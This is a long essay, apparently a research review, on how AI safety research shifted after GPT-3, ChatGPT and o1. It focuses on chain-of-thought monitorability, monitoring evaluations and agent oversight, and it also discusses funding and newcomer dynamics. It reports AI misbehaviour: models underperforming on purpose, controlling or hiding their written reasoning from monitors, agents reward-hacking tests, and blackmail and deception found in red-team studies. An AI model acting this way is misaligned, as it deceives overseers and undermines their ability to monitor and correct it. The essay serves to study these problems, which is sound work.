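*Chain of Thought Monitorability* had authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon, AISI, and several universities and nonprofits. Rohin Shah, who had reviewed the field in 2019, was one of three senior authors. Evan Hubinger, who was at MIRI when he answered Cotra in 2021, took part as an Anthropic employee. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever were among four outside endorsers. Nobody from MIRI signed. The researchers spoke for themselves and did not commit their employers to anything, which made agreement easier.

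Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a monitor might learn something from a model's chain of thought. The model may tend to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to, though that tendency can change. The stronger reason is that the model may be unable to do hard tasks without writing out its reasoning.

This follows from the design of the transformer, which nearly all frontier models use. A transformer processes text through a fixed stack of layers, each passing its results up to the next. While the model is computing one word, nothing from a higher layer can return to a lower one. Results can return only through the written word, which the model processes again from the bottom of the stack. If a task needs more consecutive steps than the stack can fit, some intermediate results have to pass through the written text, much as people use paper for long multiplication.

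Korbak and colleagues argue that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently hard tasks, and that by default people can understand what it writes there. The first claim is close to a mathematical fact about the transformer's design. The second is an observation about current models, which learned to write from human text and mostly still use words in their usual senses, though a model could in principle give them private meanings.

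Even if both parts hold, the text may include the reasoning needed for the task but omit the part that would reveal misbehavior. Some harmful actions may also need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI with important work. Korbak and colleagues think the most serious risks, such as sabotage that requires planning and avoiding detection, probably do need a lot of reasoning, but they treat this as an open question. They also warn that a harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence of safety on any task the model could have done without one.

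The earlier findings on faithfulness now look less damaging. In a talk that autumn, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) argued that researchers had exaggerated the problem by testing models on questions too easy to require written reasoning. He cited work from Google DeepMind and the testing organisation METR suggesting that written reasoning becomes more faithful as tasks get harder.

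The paper calls the opportunity fragile for four reasons:

- More reinforcement learning could make the text drift away from readable English, since rewards for correct answers don't require anyone to understand the working.
- Developers might train the chain of thought directly, to make it shorter or more presentable.
- Training on the final answer can also affect the chain of thought, because the same network writes both.
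- New designs might let models do long reasoning internally, without writing any of it down.

Korbak and colleagues asked researchers to study which kinds of training make chains of thought less informative, whether models can conceal their reasoning on purpose, how to build better monitors, and how good monitoring has to be before anyone relies on it. They asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results in the system cards that accompany new models, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. They did not ask for a ban on training the chain of thought, and thought a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability if process supervision greatly improved a model's alignment. They made no recommendation on showing chains of thought to the public, because embarrassing examples would put companies under pressure to clean them up.

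In its guidance, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly suggests that a developer might turn down a change that makes a model slightly more capable but much harder to read. It treats this as one consideration among many.

### Measuring monitorability

The request for measurements had the quickest effect. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) introduced 13 evaluations of three kinds, with 24 test environments in total. In each evaluation, an AI model acting as a monitor tries to work out something about another model's behaviour.

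| Kind of test | What the researchers do | What the monitor has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change something about a task, for instance by adding a hint, and see whether the model behaves differently | Why the behaviour changed |
| Process | Choose a problem with only a few valid solutions, which experts list in advance | Which solution the model used |
| Outcome-property | Choose a task on which researchers can reliably detect something about the result, such as cheating | Whether the result has that property |

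The score, g-mean², is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that flags everything or nothing therefore scores 0.

In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did substantially better than one that saw only actions and answers. Models that reasoned at greater length were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI tracked monitorability during two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found no meaningful decline. This eased the first of the four worries for the time being, though two runs are a very small sample.

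Model size was more of a problem for monitoring. A larger network can do more work inside its layers before each word, so it has less need to write out its reasoning. OpenAI found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could nearly match a larger one and be much easier to monitor, but would need more computing time, which OpenAI called a "monitorability tax". The size of this tax is uncertain, because OpenAI trained each model in the comparison only once and the middle-sized one didn't fit the pattern well. Monitors also did very badly on one test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

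In Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, OpenAI released most of the tests that April and promised to report results for future reasoning models for as long as monitoring remained important to its safety strategy. The researchers also explained why they had stopped asking for complete faithfulness. A model that multiplies large numbers may leave out the step that two times two is four, which makes its chain of thought incomplete, but a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the reasoning.

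Guan and colleagues had also found an error in their earlier method. To test an intervention, they ran each problem 30 times with it and 30 times without it, then kept the problems where it seemed to increase the behaviour they were studying. But when an intervention has no effect, chance alone will produce an apparent increase about half the time. Late in one training run, the model had mostly stopped underperforming on purpose, so the monitor was being tested on random mistakes and seemed to be getting worse at detecting deliberate underperformance. The researchers now use some of the runs to decide whether an effect is real and the others to score the monitor. With this correction, they could no longer treat the decline as a real result.

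### Whether o1 created the agenda

Lanham's proposal of August 2022 had already set out the agenda's problem, its method and a reason to think the method would help. The release of o1 made that reason much stronger. In 2022, chatbots could often answer just as well without written reasoning, so researchers could reasonably doubt that the reasoning had much to do with the answer. After o1, the most capable models got much of their advantage from written reasoning, and developers had mostly not trained that reasoning to look good.

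Reasoning models also made the problem urgent for companies, which could now accidentally make chains of thought less useful for safety. OpenAI later discovered that it had mistakenly let chains of thought affect the reward while training some of its models. It investigated and concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have had much effect. Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra worry the incident would otherwise have caused. Such an investigation and review would have made little sense before anyone relied on chains of thought for safety.

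o1 deserves only part of the credit, since R1 followed within about four months and other companies soon had reasoning models as well. Nor had many researchers seen the opportunity coming. Korbak put it down to luck, recalling that ten years earlier people had expected agents to reason in long lists of numbers that nobody could read. Lanham and Ought were ready for it because they had already been working on language models.

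### The bet at the end of 2026

The signs were still good in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that frontier models had little ability to control their written reasoning when instructed to. A model that can't control what it writes in its reasoning is also unlikely to conceal much there.

By September this confidence was fading. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, appeared to do less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had co-written the 2025 position paper, warned of a race towards models that nobody can monitor. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical essay, quotes OpenAI's system card, which acknowledges that Astra scored lower than earlier models on the company's standard tests of monitorability.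 The essay predicts that within a year, monitoring visible reasoning will very probably no longer be able to do the job OpenAI currently uses it for. Outsiders could debate this because OpenAI had kept its promise to publish the scores. The request for openness was succeeding, but monitorability, which it was meant to protect, was declining.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Low, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) then looked for causes by measuring how well models can reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Models that started out better at predicting text could reason better without writing, as could models with some newer designs. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase that control. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect stand-ins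 for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

The position paper had predicted some of this. New designs and reinforcement learning were among its four reasons for concern. Ordinary improvement in text prediction was not, although Korbak and colleagues mentioned elsewhere in the paper that better internal reasoning would leave fewer tasks on which a model has to write out its reasoning. That cause is the hardest for the agenda to deal with, because a company can decide not to train the chain of thought or adopt a new design, but it is very unlikely to stop making its models better at predicting text.

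AISI had expected oversight to weaken. Its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) used 25 expert interviews to map how this might happen. AISI then tracked the properties that monitoring depends on while testing unreleased models. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

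Without writing any working, Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes. The argument that hard tasks force models to reason in text still applies, but only to tasks above the new level. When told to, recent models could also control what their written reasoning contained better than earlier models could, though they struggled to keep this up over very long texts. AISI doesn't know how often they do this in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

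A statistical error like the one Guan and colleagues found could not easily explain all of this, because the evidence now comes from two organisations and several kinds of measurement.

Some researchers are trying to make chains of thought easier to monitor again. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 3 December 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own answer. This stage involves no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. The team, which includes David Krueger, tested it on three models whose chains of thought had deliberately been made less informative, and monitoring improved in all three. It is unknown whether the method would work on a frontier model whose chain of thought became less informative for other reasons. The proposal also brings back direct training of the chain of thought,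 and OpenAI had advised against strong forms of such training less than two years earlier.

### What the agents of 2025 and 2026 changed

Companies increasingly use the newest models as agents, which work through long tasks with little supervision. This has shifted priorities again, most clearly towards monitoring AI systems while they work. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) calls monitorability a priority research area because developers have no way yet to guarantee that agents will do what they are meant to do. AISI cites recent cases in which agents did something else, one of them in its own tests.

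OpenAI's practice has moved in the same direction. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors agents used internally. Probes first check the model's internal activity, followed by an AI reviewer. Other AI systems investigate suspicious cases, and people respond to the findings. Researchers struggled for years to show practical uses for interpretability, but it now provides the first layer of a working safeguard. Reading the chain of thought is becoming one method among several, as Korbak and colleagues recommended from the start.

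The same system gives AI a growing part in safety work, since agents carry out investigations that staff would otherwise do. The Superalignment team already aimed to hand alignment research to AI in 2023, and the agents of 2026 have made that plan more practical. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that people already use AI systems to speed up AI research and development, and it lists AI safety research among the high-stakes settings where agents may work.

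Automated alignment research would depend heavily on two subjects that reasoning models brought to attention, reward hacking and readable reasoning. An agent that has learned to pass tests without doing the task could produce alignment results that look convincing but are wrong, and people would have the most trouble noticing the errors in the areas where they need help. Reading the agent's reasoning, if it is readable, would be one of the better ways to catch this.

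It is too early to see the agents' effect in the publication counts, because most research responding to the models of late 2026 will appear in 2027 or later.

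## Why did the field move: new people, access, money or company interests?

Newcomers account for most of the change in published safety research up to 2024. There is much less evidence that established researchers switched subjects. The causes are also hard to separate, because alignment researchers helped build GPT-3 and ChatGPT, so researchers were partly reacting to their own field's work.

### Newcomers and people who switched

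A field's typical subject can change because existing researchers switch topics or because newcomers start on the newest one. Suppose 20 of a field's 100 researchers study language models, and then 300 people join, 240 of whom also study them. The share rises from 20 to 65 percent even though nobody switched. The difference matters because researchers who switch have usually compared the new topic with one they knew well, while newcomers may never have considered the alternatives.

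Existing safety researchers switching to chatbots can't explain the jump in safety papers after ChatGPT, because there were too few of them. The Tracker counted 48 safety papers in 2022 and 370 in 2024. Even if everyone who wrote the 2022 papers had switched and tripled their output, they would have written only 144 of the 370.

The Tracker's compilers also searched the full text of the safety papers for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found a link in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019, and in 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text they could get, or 16 percent. Nine papers are a poor baseline, but the share also fell when compared with all the earlier years together. About 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had a link over the whole period, which means about a third did before 2026. The known safety groups were publishing far more than before, but the number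 of papers without a link grew faster, from 4 to 804. The compilers think they missed around a tenth of the links, which would raise the 2026 figure only to 17 or 18 percent.

Many authors without a link must be experienced researchers from elsewhere in AI, such as those who went from fooling image classifiers to fooling chatbots. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, an analysis of safety-related articles, found that the largest producers were Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, all known for AI research in general.

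MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is a training programme that pairs people entering AI safety with mentors. It had 60 scholars in its research phase in summer 2023, according to *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, and 63 the following winter. By summer 2024 it had about 90. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 52 percent of that winter's presentations featured interpretability. The summer 2024 programme added at least four governance mentors.

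These numbers are weak evidence of changes of mind, because the scholars' choices depended on the mentors. According to MATS's *Winter 2024*, 16 of the 20 mentors that winter were new, so the mix of projects could have changed even if applicants' interests had not. Ryan Kidd of MATS writes that the programme accepts about 15 percent of applicants and that researchers often need to train as apprentices to one of a small number of mentors. If a few mentors take up a new model, dozens of newcomers may follow within a year. Newcomers also publish quickly. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 75 percent of the scholars in a follow-on phase published their results in some form, and that 61 percent were working full-time on AI safety within five months.

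There are only scattered cases of individual researchers switching focus, and they moved in different directions. Paul Christiano recalls in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that John Schulman, whose team at OpenAI built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and moved to language models after GPT-3 did well. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, about seven months after the GPT-3 paper, to return to theory. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, began with research far from agent foundations but had made it his main focus by 2026.

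MIRI may also have led some researchers to switch. A commenter on a later essay by John Wentworth argued that when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that all research like MIRI's was hopeless. If that is right, some of the movement away from theory in the early 2020s was a response to MIRI's failure and had little to do with GPT-3.

### Access to the models

Researchers need access to a model to experiment on it. In 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic gave lack of access as the reason earlier alignment research had mostly dealt with specialised systems, isolated techniques or theory. In a passage Ngo quotes in *What just happened?*, they wrote that the field had once had an excuse, since "general purpose, highly capable AIs were not available for investigation". They had just trained such a model and wanted others to see its value, but their description of earlier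 research is fair.

What outsiders could do changed in steps.

| What outsiders could get | When | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| An interface to GPT-3 | By application from June 2020, by open sign-up from November 2021 | Send prompts and study the replies |
| Capable models with downloadable weights, such as Llama 2 | 2023 | Examine the network's internal activity, retrain it and use its internals to design attacks |
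| R1, a reasoning model with downloadable weights | January 2025 | Read, cut short or alter a complete chain of thought |

Researchers can do red-teaming and many evaluations through an interface, but interpretability work requires access to the weights because probes read the network's internal activity. This helps explain why outsiders could take up some subjects before others.

But access alone did not produce the surge. For a year before ChatGPT came out, anyone in a supported country could use GPT-3, and people who needed weights could download smaller models such as GPT-J. Most projects begun that year would have reached the conferences of 2022 and 2023, where safety papers were still rare. The available models may have been too weak to interest outsiders, or too few outsiders may have noticed them.

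### Wentworth's selection model

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth offers an explanation for which problems newcomers end up working on. He imagines two computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, who each join a training programme or get a small grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. Bob works on debate.

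After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for technical work on AI governance. Bob has some small but tangible results, so he feels he is making progress and carries on. His funders keep paying him because they can easily see that progress but can hardly measure whether his work makes human survival more likely. If this happens across a field, most of the people left will be working on tractable problems, even if no one ever judged those problems to be the most important.

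Wentworth thinks most of the field is working on the wrong things, but he concedes that the model doesn't require this, since the easy problems could also be the right ones. The model explains how a field can move towards a subject without many researchers changing their minds, because those who would have worked on something else have left.

He also describes a version for companies, in which the head of an AI company wants to win the race to build AGI but needs a safety strategy. One respected thinker says alignment is so hard that it rules out racing, while another's views can be stretched to fit with racing. The company adopts the second thinker's approach, perhaps in a distorted form, and hires people to work on it. This can happen without any cynicism if the head of the company is bad at noticing when a conclusion is convenient.

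New releases aren't part of the model, but they fit into it easily. A release creates a large supply of problems like Bob's. Once people could test whether a chatbot would refuse a harmful request, a beginner could get a clear result in weeks. Any convenient object of study would have had the same effect, dangerous or not, so the model predicts a shift after ChatGPT even if it taught no one anything about future AI.

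Some replies questioned the example. One commenter said that Wentworth was far too confident about both problems, and that people often call a problem hopeless when they have only met the first obstacle. No theorem rules out a practical solution to Alice's problem, so her departure may have been a mistake. Another thought that researchers had wasted about as much effort by persisting with hopeless agendas as by choosing easy ones, citing the many 2018 agendas that had made little progress. On that view, the pressure that made Alice leave is sometimes healthy.

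Wentworth's explanation of who joins the field also has problems. He blamed recruitment through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, because he thought their typical members lacked the technical background for the hardest problems. MATS's side replied that only about 20 percent of the scholars in its last four or so programmes had been undergraduates. The largest sources of applicants in the latest round were personal recommendations and posts on X, and student groups came sixth. The selection model doesn't depend on the claim about clubs, though, because it would apply to experienced engineers too.

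Interpretability fits this explanation less well. It was the most popular subject at MATS that winter, yet Wentworth largely exempted it from his criticism. He thought most interpretability research was poor, but wrote that it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have.

One researcher in the discussion supported the point about funding, writing that they were much happier after they stopped grinding out papers, but would have stopped sooner if short grants hadn't required visible progress. Someone replying from MATS's side agreed that new researchers should have one or two years to explore without having to think about six-month grants.

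### Grants and their conditions

Open Philanthropy dominates charitable funding for safety research. The Tracker found it in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute, the next largest philanthropic funders. Its opinion about language models could therefore change the prospects of almost every safety researcher who depended on donations.

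But 120 papers are about 5 percent of the safety papers the Tracker examined. The true figure is probably higher, because the search covered only the beginning of each paper's acknowledgements, but it would have to be many times higher for Open Philanthropy to have paid for most of the growth. Even if all 120 papers had appeared in 2024, they would have made up less than a third of that year's total.

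Open Philanthropy had more influence over what its applicants proposed. An academic who already studied neural networks could adapt a project to its 2021 call for work on deep learning. Someone working on the mathematics of idealised agents would have had to seek funding elsewhere, although Open Philanthropy had made a separate grant to MIRI in 2020.

The terms of a grant can matter as much as its subject. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* found that 29 percent of the alumni who responded were doing alignment research independently, which usually means living on grants or savings. According to one commenter on *What just happened?*, junior researchers copied Redwood Research's work on control, or using untrusted models safely, which Redwood had chosen for reasons particular to its own situation. Because the junior researchers had small grants or places on short programmes, they felt they had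 to start building things by about the third day. The commenter thought that many had partly wasted their time and would have done better to spend six weeks reading about why anyone was working on control.

Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, described a group that withheld ideas for making language models more capable. Its members discussed several at a retreat in early 2023, including giving models space to write out their thoughts. They deliberately published none of them and continued their theoretical work on agents made up of other agents. The group then had trouble keeping staff and raising money, and Kulveit believes it would have grown if it had pursued the ideas about language models. Nobody can check that, and the group was growing reasonably fast again by 2026. But Kulveit is right that people rarely get credit for work they chose not to do.

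### Ngo's account of who built the models

In *What just happened?* (2026), Ngo argues that people who thought of themselves as alignment researchers were central to building GPT-3, ChatGPT and the main rivals to both. On his account, it is wrong to treat these releases as events outside alignment research to which researchers then responded.

Dario Amodei, first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips. One of his arguments for larger models was that better safety research required them. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that OpenAI wanted a language model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". As Ngo understands it, Christiano opposed this strategy inside the company, while Geoffrey Irving, who worked on debate, supported it.

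ChatGPT's direct predecessor was WebGPT, a model that could search the internet. Schulman, another co-author of *Concrete Problems*, was working on WebGPT in 2021 and argued that a model would be more honest if it could look things up. His argument persuaded several researchers who cared about alignment to join the project. OpenAI later reused much of the code for ChatGPT, which someone on the team described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Another former member of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team confirmed in the comments that people had made the honesty argument, and recalled telling everyone involved that it was a bad one.

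Irving moved to DeepMind and convinced people there that language models deserved more attention. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, the company's first large language model, and he then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, later said he had expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy. According to Ngo, researchers at Anthropic wanted to make an assistant helpful, honest and harmless, and had to build the assistant first.

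If this is right, some researchers helped make GPT-3 because they already wanted to do alignment research on language models, and its release then gave everyone else a reason to do the same. This would change how to read the order of events in earlier sections, because a graph with releases marked on it would show research increasing after GPT-3 but not that an earlier research plan was part of the cause.

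Ngo relies on his own memory, private conversations and two books about the companies, and he writes to hold people to account. He has withdrawn at least one claim, that Amodei was unwilling to hold back the scaling laws paper, because a reader pointed out that OpenAI had kept the paper unpublished for about six months. I have seen no reply that disputes the main outline of his account of who worked on what, which is much easier to check than his account of why they did it.

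### Christiano's defence of RLHF

Christiano had answered an earlier form of this criticism in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. He wrote that he had seen RLHF as a first step. Before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they weren't interested in what might go wrong with it. He thought that more ambitious methods such as debate needed the same machinery, and that researchers could learn more about RLHF's failures by building it than by arguing about it.

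His history supports part of Ngo's account by showing how early the interest in language models began. In mid-2017, more than two years before GPT-3, Christiano and his OpenAI colleague Alec Radford built a prototype that applied RLHF to an older kind of language model. It didn't look promising enough to expand, but Christiano still hoped to have a version for language models in the first half of 2018.

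On the downsides, Christiano wrote that RLHF was not yet very important commercially. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the defence appeared, found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT's success. He argued that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. Christiano attributed the success to the chat format, easy access and the public's ignorance of how good language models had already become. He thought OpenAI could have done about as well by training the model to imitate good conversations.

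Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka was comparing his $10 billion with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so he was claiming an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano was willing to accept that, and estimated that cancelling ChatGPT's release would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka still thought each dollar of this money sped up AGI several times as much as the average dollar spent on AI. Christiano later added a footnote to his defence, guessing that his own work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

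They also disagreed about whether anything could have replaced RLHF. Habryka pointed to Bing's hostile chatbot, which he considered commercially hopeless and which Microsoft seemed to have trained without RLHF. That would be good evidence that RLHF mattered, but the claim about the chatbot's training was Gwern's guess. Christiano was confident that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway, and named Schulman as a likely candidate. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had made a strong case against it.

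Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, resumed the argument in a reply to *What just happened?*. He said he would have made the same choices as Christiano, and that if those choices had made things worse, he should rethink his own career. But he didn't think Ngo had shown this, because Ngo had described the downsides in detail and assumed the benefits were close to zero. Marks also defended starting with simple methods, arguing that if researchers had gone straight to debate and it had worked, they couldn't have told whether debate had helped or whether human judgements alone would have been enough.

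Ngo answered that nobody could reliably calculate what would have happened otherwise, and said his main charge was that people had talked themselves into doing what they already wanted to do. That charge is a weaker basis for condemning the work than demonstrated harm would be. Alignment researchers still developed the method OpenAI used for ChatGPT, which is the narrower point that matters here, and even Christiano's low estimate of the method's importance is compatible with it.

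### What companies had reason to support

Marks thinks it is basically inevitable that progress in alignment will help companies sell AI, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. This gives companies a reason to pay for research on whatever their customers complain about, and each new product brings new complaints. A chatbot that invents facts or can be jailbroken is a more immediate business problem than a possible flaw in the goals of some future system. Company interests can therefore move research towards the newest model even when the researchers care mainly about long-term risk.

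The overlap can be partly measured. In the same discussion, a researcher who co-wrote *Safetywashing*, a study of safety benchmarks, reported that about half of the benchmarks the team tested correlated strongly with models' general abilities. On those benchmarks, a company can improve its safety score just by making a more capable model.

Companies also influence what their staff may say. A former member of DeepMind's policy and communications staff, who joined in 2018, recalled that researchers were told to dismiss questions about extinction risk as science-fiction alarmism and move on to the benefits of AI. The safety team could publish more freely only after months of internal argument. Some of the later increase in visible safety work may therefore come from companies relaxing their rules. This is one person's recollection, but it fits Krueger's memory of the subject as nearly taboo.

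Company authors still account for a small share of published safety papers. Google DeepMind appears on 107 of those in the Tracker, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, together at most a tenth of the total. The companies may have more influence on newcomers. A commenter on *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* asked whether MATS should be training people for the companies building the largest models, and thought that some scholars were partly motivated by the hope of a job there. MATS's mentors judged that 41 percent of the 56 scholars they evaluated could get an offer from a company's safety team. A student who wants such a job has a good reason to learn to work on the kind of model the company makes, whatever they believe about AGI.

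### The likeliest causes of each shift

The evidence suggests that a small number of insiders moved the field after GPT-3. Outsiders had little access to the model, the number of safety papers barely changed, and few people seem to have entered the field because of GPT-3. OpenAI's researchers were following plans from 2017, and some of them took those plans to DeepMind and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's call then spread the interest to universities. Company interests mattered mainly because only companies could pay for models of that size.

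After ChatGPT, the field moved mainly because new people entered it. Downloadable models made much of the new research possible, but there was little growth in the year before ChatGPT's release, which suggests that public attention was also needed. Grants from safety funders were too small to explain the growth. Commercial demand probably influenced what the newcomers studied, since jailbreaks and refusals were problems in products people already used, but no one has measured how much demand mattered relative to convenience. Wentworth's selection model fits this period best because it depends on there being many beginners and plenty of tractable problems.

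The shift after o1 is the one most plausibly explained by existing researchers changing subject. By then the field had hundreds of active researchers, and the number of safety papers did not grow faster when reasoning models arrived. Many of those who began studying chains of thought had probably been working on other aspects of language models, so the switch was easy. R1 gave outsiders the access to chains of thought that OpenAI had withheld, and companies wanted a way to supervise the agents they were starting to sell. The Tracker's list of papers is public, so someone could test this explanation by following individual authors from 2023 to 2026 and counting how many changed subject.

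## Do current models tell us anything about the systems alignment research is meant for?

Following the newest model makes sense only if researchers can learn something from it about the far more capable systems that worry them. Those systems don't exist yet, so researchers can test this only partially, by checking whether results from one generation of models held for the next. On that record, current models are a good guide to the faults that a training method produces, but a worse guide to how models work internally or how to fix their faults. Hardly anyone has been able to test whether an alignment method still works when people can no longer check the AI's output.

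### Ruthenis's argument

A year after ChatGPT came out, many people took comfort from how well chatbots behaved. Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, argued that this behaviour was almost irrelevant:

1. The fear of AGI comes from what humans are like. People can plan, deceive and outmanoeuvre each other, cleverer people do it better, and groups whose values differ only slightly have often fought viciously. A machine with more of the same ability could outmanoeuvre everyone.
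2. The dangerous systems are therefore those that can quietly plan how to change the real world. Humans and some human organisations are the only examples so far.
3. Language models show no sign of hidden planning, and there are good reasons to think that their training doesn't produce it.
4. So language models aren't systems of the dangerous kind, and their good behaviour tells us little about systems that are. Studying gorillas' brains won't teach anyone how to win a debate about moral philosophy with a human.

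Optimists also accepted the third step, but they concluded from it that AGI would be safe, while Ruthenis concluded that language models would never become AGI. He thought a company could make them 1,000 times larger without risking human extinction, but that they would still never do "anything really interesting" in science. He thought both were due to the same missing ability, so adding it would make a model dangerous as well as brilliant.

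He worried most about the moment when that happened. An engineer who has correctly concluded that language models are safe might change the design to fix a shortcoming, still think of the result as a language model, and not notice that the change has removed the reason for thinking it safe.

In the discussion, one commenter pointed out that AI can transform the world without surpassing people. A system with exactly a human's abilities, but cheap and 100 times as fast, could far exceed all existing alignment research within a year. The commenter also put the chance at about 15 percent that AI would automate research while still unable to do serious planning without writing it down. People could then read its plans, and most stories about secret scheming wouldn't apply. Another commenter put the chance much higher, citing theoretical results on how much transformers gain from writing out their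 steps. A third replied that human-level AI could still be dangerous in the ways people already worried about, and that developers weren't on course to make written reasoning reliable.

Ruthenis conceded that he had gone too far in trying for a provocative title. He restated his main point as a much weaker claim, that today's models may lack some of what would go on in an AGI's thinking, so it is bold to assume that an AGI will share their limitations. This claim undermines the inference that AGI will be harmless because chatbots are, but not experiments in which researchers deliberately produce a fault in a model to study it. His critic had suggested that such experiments were the better way to get relevant data.

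Later events count against the original version. Researchers who tried to provoke misbehaviour in language models have found blackmail, deception and cheating, as the news site Transformer reported in *No, alignment isn't solved*. By late 2026, AI systems had also solved some of the hardest open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Ruthenis could answer that these are no longer the systems he was writing about, because developers have since added large amounts of reinforcement learning. That would fit his story about a change whose importance people miss. But if today's models have crossed his line, they are relevant evidence by his own standard, and if they haven't, systems below the line can be far more capable than he expected.

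### Methods that depend on weak models

Even if current models are early versions of dangerous ones, the methods that work on them may not work on later models. RLHF works on chatbots largely because raters can usually tell a good reply from a bad one. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes the difficulty as a lack of ground truth, meaning a reliable answer to compare with. If a person can read a record of what an AI did and see whether anything was wrong, oversight shouldn't be very hard. If they can't, they have no reliable basis for training or testing the AI. A method could therefore pass every test on today's models only because the testers understood the work.

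People inside the companies share this worry. In early 2026 Jan Leike, who had moved to Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that basic scalable oversight methods had worked better than he expected, but he thought a lot would start to break down once models were far beyond human ability.

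Models have since overtaken people in parts of mathematics, where results are unusually easy to verify because a computer can check a formal proof even if no person can follow it. Nobody has an equivalent check for whether an AI is giving honest advice about how to train its successor.

In 2023, *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* described the usual plan as going as far as possible with methods like RLHF, then using smarter AI to strengthen human supervision and help with alignment research. It called this the most plausible plan anyone had, but too close to improvisation to be the main one.

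In an online discussion in June 2026, a commenter suggested that people who aim to align current systems will drift towards approaches that don't scale, because the easiest gains now come from methods that rely on the model being weak, though the commenter was unsure how far to believe this. The argument is much like Wentworth's selection model, but with the pressure acting on methods instead of people.

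Researchers can test part of this worry by using weaker supervisors instead of a stronger model, as Cotra proposed with sandwiching. This tests what happens when a supervisor knows less than the model, but not what happens when a model is actively trying to get past its supervisor, unless researchers train one to do so.

### The exchange of June 2026

The discussion had started with *PSA*, a short post by Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett (2026), which said that almost nobody was working directly on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They listed as exceptions the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a new organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and scattered academics and independent researchers. They wrote that most other people in AI safety did less direct work, such as evaluations, control, policy and demonstrations of risk. They didn't call this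 a mistake, and neither of them worked on alignment in their narrow sense.

A long reply put the number at a few hundred, counting research on scalable oversight, interpretability, red-teaming and how models generalise from their training. The count depends heavily on definitions, as Arb Research's estimate was higher for work on training models' behaviour alone. The reply's writer expected many lessons from the research they had counted to remain important for more powerful systems. According to the reply, many researchers now hope to align systems slightly beyond human level and work out the rest as they go. Methods for doing this don't have to work at every level of capability. But the writer saw a real chance that such methods would fail if AI began to improve itself very quickly, and thought that most people undervalued more fundamental research.

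Another commenter gave a reason why the balance might change over time. He argued that as AI improves, the problems of real systems get closer to the long-run ones, which makes incremental work look more exciting. This was evidently Paul Christiano, since the reply quotes his 2016 case for prosaic alignment as "me from 10 years ago".

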